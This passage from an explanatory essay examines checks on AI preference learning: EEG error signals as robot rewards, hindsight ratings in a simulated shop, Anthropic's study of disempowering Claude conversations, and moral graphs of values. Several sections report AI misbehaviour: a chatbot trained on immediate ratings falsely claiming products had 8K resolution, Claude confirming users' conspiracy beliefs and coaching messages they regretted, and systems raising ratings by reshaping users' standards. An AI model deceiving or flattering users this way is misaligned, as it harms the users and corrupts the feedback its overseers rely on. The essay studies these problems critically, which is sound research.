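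Later studies make the brain signal harder to interpret. *Confidence modulates exploration and exploitation in value-based learning*, from De Martino's own laboratory, suggests that the ventromedial activity in the snack experiment may mainly have reflected how sure people were of each snack's value. *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* found a strong confidence signal there when people stood to win money, but not when they could only lose it or had nothing at stake. Timing may help to separate value from confidence. In *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Shapiro and Grafton (2020) found that the region tracked the value of an offer first and confidence later, though they calculated confidence from value instead of asking participants to report it.

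Even a perfect measure of confidence would not identify mistakes. Someone who hesitates between two equally good snacks makes no mistake by taking either, and a reversal doesn't show which choice was better. The smoker may be completely sure when buying cigarettes. Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019), in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, linked activity in some of the same regions to how badly a choice broke the rules of consistency, but they defined violations using their own index and did not measure whether the person wanted to take the choice back.

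### Training machines on error signals

Engineers have started to use brain responses as rewards for machines. They mostly work with error-related potentials, a wider group of signals that includes responses to seeing a machine make a mistake. A program called a decoder learns to recognise these signals in electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure voltage on the scalp.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to carry a can past a lemon, a cereal box and other obstacles. If the decoder put the probability of an error response at p, the arm received

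reward = 1 − p

so a likely error, with p = 0.9, earned only 0.1. The researchers combined this with ordinary rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions. They compared the result with an arm that had only the ordinary rewards, and with one that also had hand-written guidance about the best path.

| Rewards | Success early in training | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards only | 0% | 1% | 0% |
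| Ordinary rewards plus EEG | 2% | 17% | 39% |
| Ordinary rewards plus path guidance | 6% | 25% | 54% |

The decoder was typically right 70% to 90% of the time, so a machine can still learn a lot from a noisy signal. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also reports faster learning on an arm with seven joints. But Kim and colleagues replayed recordings of 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier experiment, not the arm that carried the can. The recordings were labeled by whether that robot had made an error, and they can't show how close to a lemon those people would want an arm to pass. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a thesis on the same experiment, leaves live recording to future work.

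Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used people's own judgements of error in *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency*. Twelve people watched a figure move through a maze and pressed a button whenever it disobeyed an arrow. The best decoder of their error-related potentials was about 82% accurate when people had only the picture, and 91% when tones and vibrations also signalled the error correctly. With a misleading tone and no vibration, accuracy was 82%.

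Those numbers may overstate how well the decoder recognised a judgement. The researchers analysed the EEG around the button press for errors, but around the moment the figure reached a junction for other trials. The decoder could therefore have partly learned to detect button presses. The participants were also judging whether the figure had followed the arrow, and may not have cared where it went.

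A decoder with this kind of accuracy would raise many false alarms if mistakes were rare. Suppose a person makes 1,000 choices and would call 50 of them mistakes. A decoder that is right 90% of the time about both kinds of choice would flag 45 of the mistakes and 95 choices the person was happy with, so about two thirds of its flags would be wrong. Averaging over many repetitions can help when a robot makes the same movement thousands of times, but not with a choice a person may make only once, such as buying a house.

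Other systems use signals that are further from self-judgement. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, recorded the brain activity of 20 people in a driving simulator while the car in front braked without warning. They trained a program that predicted from the view of the road, with 82% accuracy, whether the driver's brain would respond strongly. They then used its predictions to train a self-driving system. In the braking test the system scored 79 out of 100, compared with 66 for one trained on 2,000 human comparisons of video clips, though scores varied widely between training runs.

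The brain response in this study follows surprising events and grows with mental effort, but it doesn't indicate whether the driving was good or bad. The researchers made that judgment by giving the response a weight of −1, so that the system would avoid whatever provoked it. With a weight of +1, the same recordings would have rewarded the system for getting into emergencies. Everyone agrees that the weight should be negative for car crashes, but a strong response to a cigarette could come from a smoker who craves it or from one who is disgusted by it.

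Some researchers are trying functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to measure blood flow in the brain. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) proposes it partly because EEG signals are brief and easily contaminated. The paper aims to estimate how well a machine is performing, not just whether it has made an error. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses such signals to train a robot from a limited set of existing recordings. A graded signal would be an improvement, but it would still measure performance at a task someone else set.

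### What the decoder learns from

Armstrong and Ku need to know what a person disapproves of and why. If a smoker's brain produced a clear error signal while they were buying cigarettes, the signal could be about the craving, the price, the brand, or having forgotten to buy milk. Armstrong's scheme would treat each of these differently. Many endorsements also don't happen at a particular moment when a decoder could look for them. A smoker can wish for years that they didn't want cigarettes, even while asleep or thinking about football.

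A decoder for endorsements would also need examples to learn from. In the maze, an arrow shows which moves are wrong, and in the gambling games a formula can stand in for regret. Neither method can show whether a craving is part of what someone values, so researchers would probably have to ask people and train the decoder to predict their answers. If the people in the training data had misremembered their choices or judged them by how they turned out, the decoder would learn to reproduce those errors.

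Suppose the smoker says they have no regrets, but the decoder gives an 80% probability of regret. During training, the researchers would have counted this as an error by the decoder. To trust the decoder over the smoker now, they need a reason to think the training answers were more honest than this one. They might have one if they collected the training answers in private, from people with nothing to gain by lying, and the smoker is now answering in front of family. Like Armstrong's lie detector, the decoder could then detect a polite lie, but not a smoker's sincere misjudgment of their own life, because it was trained to treat sincere answers as correct.

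A more direct test would be to scan people while they make choices, let them review those choices later as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, and check whether the scans predict which choices they call mistakes. The snack experiment came close, but it recorded only that people chose differently the second time, not whether they thought their first choice was wrong or just wanted something else.

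## Later and considered judgements as a check on what AI users say they like

Companies that make chatbots already collect people's ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers on a huge scale, and they train a reward model to predict those judgements. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually alongside training on written guidelines and AI-generated examples.

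Most of these ratings record what someone thought just after reading an answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, a May 2026 paper, warns that such ratings may reflect how fluent an answer is more than what happens when people act on it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their job can't know how the advice will turn out when they rate it. Several researchers have therefore tried to check the first rating against a later or more considered one.

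### Rating a purchase after it arrives

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built an imaginary online shop. A customer needs something specific, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see every detail of the products, but the customer has to ask. The customer then buys one product or none, and the researchers score the result:

- 0 for buying nothing
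- −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement
- (lowest price of a suitable product) ÷ (price paid) for buying one that does

If the cheapest 8K television costs $800, a customer who pays $1,000 for a different 8K set scores 0.8, and one who buys a 4K set scores −1.

Immediate ratings reward false promises in this shop, because a customer who wrongly believes they are getting an 8K television is happy when the chat ends. As Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on such ratings, satisfaction rose while the real scores fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot said two of the three products had 8K resolution when none did.

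They instead simulated the purchase, revealed whether the product was suitable, and only then collected the rating. The training ratings came from a larger language model rather than real customers. The model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 training examples for each task.

The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

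| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average first rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average real score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. Hindsight training also seemed to make the model more truthful outside the shop. On a benchmark of how well models avoid making things up, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training but fell to 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

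In the human study, a mistake is a purchase that the buyer sends back. Liang and colleagues trusted this later judgement over the first rating, and they had unusually good grounds to, because they had assigned participants their requirements and so knew which purchases were wrong. But this also means that participants could regret a purchase only because they had been misinformed about it. They could not discover that they didn't care about 8K after all. The experiment is good evidence that later judgements can correct false beliefs, but it did not test conflicts, like the smoker's, between two things the same person wants.

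Simulated consequences may also be inaccurate. Liang and colleagues argue that this does less harm than it might seem, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. Outcome bias may also matter less, since training averages over many lucky and unlucky results. But averaging wouldn't remove a consistent error in the simulation, and predicting what a smoker will think in thirty years is much harder than looking up a television's resolution. The designers would also have to decide how far ahead to look, since a simulation that stopped five minutes after a cigarette would often show that the smoker was satisfied.

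### Regret in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at what people said and rated in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for their potential for "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

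Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three.

To see how people rated such conversations, the team classified more than 500,000 others that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation, whether the potential disempowerment concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions.

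The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. In a group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote or coached. Many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with signs that someone had acted against their values, or adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own, got a much smaller share of thumbs up than average.

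This resembles the reversal in the shop, but it is weaker evidence because Liang and colleagues asked the same people twice, whereas Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations. Their classifier also often relied on expressions of regret to identify the harmful cases. Someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to give a thumbs up, so the low ratings partly result from how the researchers chose the cases. The high ratings for risky conversations are more informative, although people who leave ratings may not be typical users.

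Sharma and colleagues treated regret as a sign that an action conflicted with the person's values. The words "it wasn't me" support this, because they are a complaint about the message itself and not just the reply. But many of these messages had led to arguments, rejection or blocking. If a former partner had replied warmly, the sender might have been delighted with the same message. We can't tell from the transcripts how much of the regret came from the result.

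Regret also misses some of the worst cases. In another group of about 50, people adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had confirmed. Some ended relationships or lost money, but most went on believing and expressed no regret. Users gave such conversations a thumbs up more often than average. A system that counted only the mistakes users recognized themselves would record these conversations as successes. To classify them as harmful, the researchers had to judge them by whether the belief was accurate, not by the user's opinion.

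Value judgements are harder to classify, because there is often no agreed fact to check them against. The researchers looked for people handing over their moral judgement to Claude, for example by saying that they trusted only its ethical guidance. But some people may want to do that. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and say that deferring isn't harmful in itself. That desire is a meta-preference about how to decide. If someone still held it after careful thought, a scheme based on their own judgements would have to respect it.

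The study also tested whether a reward model would encourage disempowering answers. Claude wrote 3,600 test conversations, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw out such answers. They then generated 32 answers to each and scored them with a reward model. Choosing higher-scoring answers did not much change how common disempowering ones were. So this reward model did not simply reproduce the users' apparent liking for such answers, but it did not correct for it either.

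More recent work suggests that a chatbot might get worse immediate reactions when it contradicts people. Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers analyse conversations from April and May 2026. Early results from a group at Oxford show that people were more positive when Claude was warm, and that they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. This is only a correlation, and people may also push back because Claude is wrong.

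### Is a later judgement a better one?

The shoppers' second rating was better because they had learned something in between. Time alone may not improve people's judgements. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared people's choices about when to use AI help with the reasons they gave. The effort a task required best predicted their choices, while its urgency predicted almost nothing. People mentioned urgency in about 20% of the reasons they gave at the time, but in 66% of 50 survey responses afterwards. Looking back seems to have made their explanations less accurate. They may also have been describing what they thought *should* matter, and their choices can't show that they were wrong about that.

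A later judgement is more convincing when it agrees with an earlier one. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study on predicting which social media sessions people will regret, cites an analysis of more than 34,000 smartphone screenshots. That analysis found that people's regret was highest when they had drifted away from what they picked up the phone to do. In those cases, the person's earlier intention and later regret both count against the scrolling. The urge to keep scrolling resembles the kind of desire Watson describes, which makes something look good only while the desire lasts. Agreement between intention and regret is better evidence of a mistake than regret alone, though people sometimes make bad plans and feel guilty about breaking them.

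### Which value is wiser?

People can also make a considered judgement before anything has gone wrong. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute asked 500 Americans to judge which values were wiser than others, combined the answers into a moral graph, and reported the results in *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*

Each participant picked a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. GPT-4, an AI model from OpenAI, interviewed the participant about what a good answer should take into account, and wrote a card describing the value behind their view.

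The cards follow an earlier theory from Edelman's *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (2021). He defines a value as something a person attends to when choosing because it is part of how they want to live, not just because it is useful. One of his tests is whether the person would happily leave the task to a clone. A driver who watches the road only to avoid a crash would let the clone do it, but someone who has decided to be more honest with friends would want to do that themselves.

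GPT-4 then wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser. By the researchers' definition, value A is wiser than value B in a given situation if someone who learns to choose by A no longer needs B. This might be because A clarifies what was important about B, or balances that with something else that matters. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, each pointing to a value that most participants judged wiser.

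The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, so a value also rose when people favoured the values it had beaten. In the abortion case, women who had considered an abortion themselves expressed the value "informed autonomy" most often. It rose towards the top of this ranking as more judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The researchers present this as some evidence that the method brings out relevant experience, though it is only one value in one case.

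In this study, the error is choosing by the less wise value. Participants identified it by endorsing a fictional person's change of values, rather than by correcting a choice of their own. The researchers supplied the definition of wisdom and decided to trust these endorsements. When participants saw where their own value had ended up, 89% thought its position was fair. That is encouraging, since many had seen other people rank a different value as wiser, but the result could still be wrong even if the process was fair.

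The main source of bias is the stories. The researchers had GPT-4 write them so that each change would seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They found only one small loop in the graph, which they ignored when ranking the values. The lack of loops could mean that people largely agree about wisdom, or that GPT-4 is consistent about which changes it makes sound wise. The graph also had little more than one arrow per value, so a loop had few chances to form. Telling each story in reverse as well would help, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck tested the opposite of each rule. If participants approved of both directions, the graph would reflect the storytelling more than their values.

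The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an early report on the project, set the goal of a single AI model that people across ideological groups would consider wise. Klingefjord later raised $5,550 towards training an openly available model (*Wise AI*), and the funding page lists the grant as complete. The 2024 paper left open whether people would prefer a model trained on a moral graph. The project has since broadened. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose more structured descriptions of values for institutions such as markets and governments as well as for AI systems. They describe this approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

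### Are preferences the wrong starting point?

Edelman and colleagues also criticise attempts to repair preferences with meta-preferences, which are preferences about preferences. A ranking of options records what someone prefers but not why. A person who puts their career before their relationships may be ambitious or giving in to social pressure, and the ranking is the same either way. In their view, adding meta-preferences or discarding choices made under addiction doesn't solve this, because both repairs rely on judgements that can't be derived from the preferences themselves.

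This is close to Armstrong's point about normative assumptions, but their alternative needs such assumptions too, because somebody has to decide where to draw the line between values and tastes, fads or addictions. In the moral graph, the researchers' definition of wisdom and GPT-4's stories partly determined where that line fell.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects treating preferences as basic, whether as what human values consist of, as the way to learn about them, or as what an AI system ought to satisfy. It proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate. Such standards are appealing because we can apply them without waiting for anyone's regret. A shop assistant who says that a 4K television is 8K, for example, has done the job badly, whatever rating the customer gives. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based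 Value-alignment*, notes that philosophers increasingly question whether an AI system that matches people's preferences also matches their values.

Role standards are less helpful when a smoker asks an AI assistant to order cigarettes. A good assistant respects what people want and also looks out for them, so it still needs a way to tell whether the order is a mistake. Negotiation could settle what assistants should do in general, such as following a rule the smoker made last week, but it can't show whether this smoker made the rule because they want to quit or because their family was in the room.

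### When AI shapes the judgement

All these checks become less reliable if the AI system influences the judgements meant to correct it. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that this influence is unavoidable. They review evidence that people form preferences partly by using tools, talking to others and answering questions, and that preferences have several layers, from passing wants to goals, identity and values. They therefore treat alignment as a problem of controlling how an AI system changes people over time as well as satisfying their current preferences.

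A simplified version of their model shows the difficulty. Let w be the state of the world, v the standards by which a person judges it, and a the AI system's action. The action can change both:

w′ = f(w, a)

v′ = g(v, a)

The person's later rating depends on w′ and v′, so the system can raise it by improving the person's situation or by changing the person, as Armstrong's regret-minimiser does. *Constructive Alignment* points out that a definition of alignment based only on satisfying expressed preferences doesn't distinguish between the two.

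The mathematics of RLHS assumes that the customer's preferences stay fixed. Its simulation keeps the chatbot from distorting the facts that the customer sees later, but the conversation can still change what the customer wants. A chatbot could tell them that nobody can see the difference between 4K and 8K from a sofa. If the customer accepts this, they will keep the 4K set and report no regret. The return rate would be the same whether the chatbot had given them useful advice or talked them out of something they cared about. The experiment largely avoided this problem by giving participants a fixed requirement, but real customers can change their minds about what they need.

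There is some evidence that AI systems can affect the judgements used as a check. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study of real conflicts between people, in which talking to a flattering AI model made participants less willing to repair the relationship. Someone who is told they were right has less reason to regret what they did. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which writing with an opinionated AI model shifted the opinions people expressed in their writing.

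Kanwal and Tran want changes in people's preferences to be coherent, based on accurate beliefs, protected from manipulation and "reflectively endorsed". The last condition is a weak safeguard if the person endorses the change afterwards, because they would be judging it by the standards it gave them, like Carlsmith's imaginary victim of brainwashing. The conditions about accuracy and manipulation could catch some of these cases, but someone else has to define and enforce those conditions.

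One partial remedy is to record people's standards before the AI system can influence them, in the spirit of Armstrong's suggestion that a system should learn from data it can't affect. A shop could ask customers what they need before the chat and compare their later ratings with those answers. But this comparison would also count against a chatbot that changed customers' standards by teaching them something true and useful about televisions.

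Researchers could instead compare people who use a chatbot with similar people who don't. Suppose one group of smokers spends a year using a chatbot that calls every cigarette a free choice, and another group uses one that calls smoking shameful. If the first group then regrets smoking less than smokers who used neither chatbot, and the second regrets it more, the differences would show how much each chatbot changed people's judgements. The researchers would still have to decide which group's regret best reflects its members' values.
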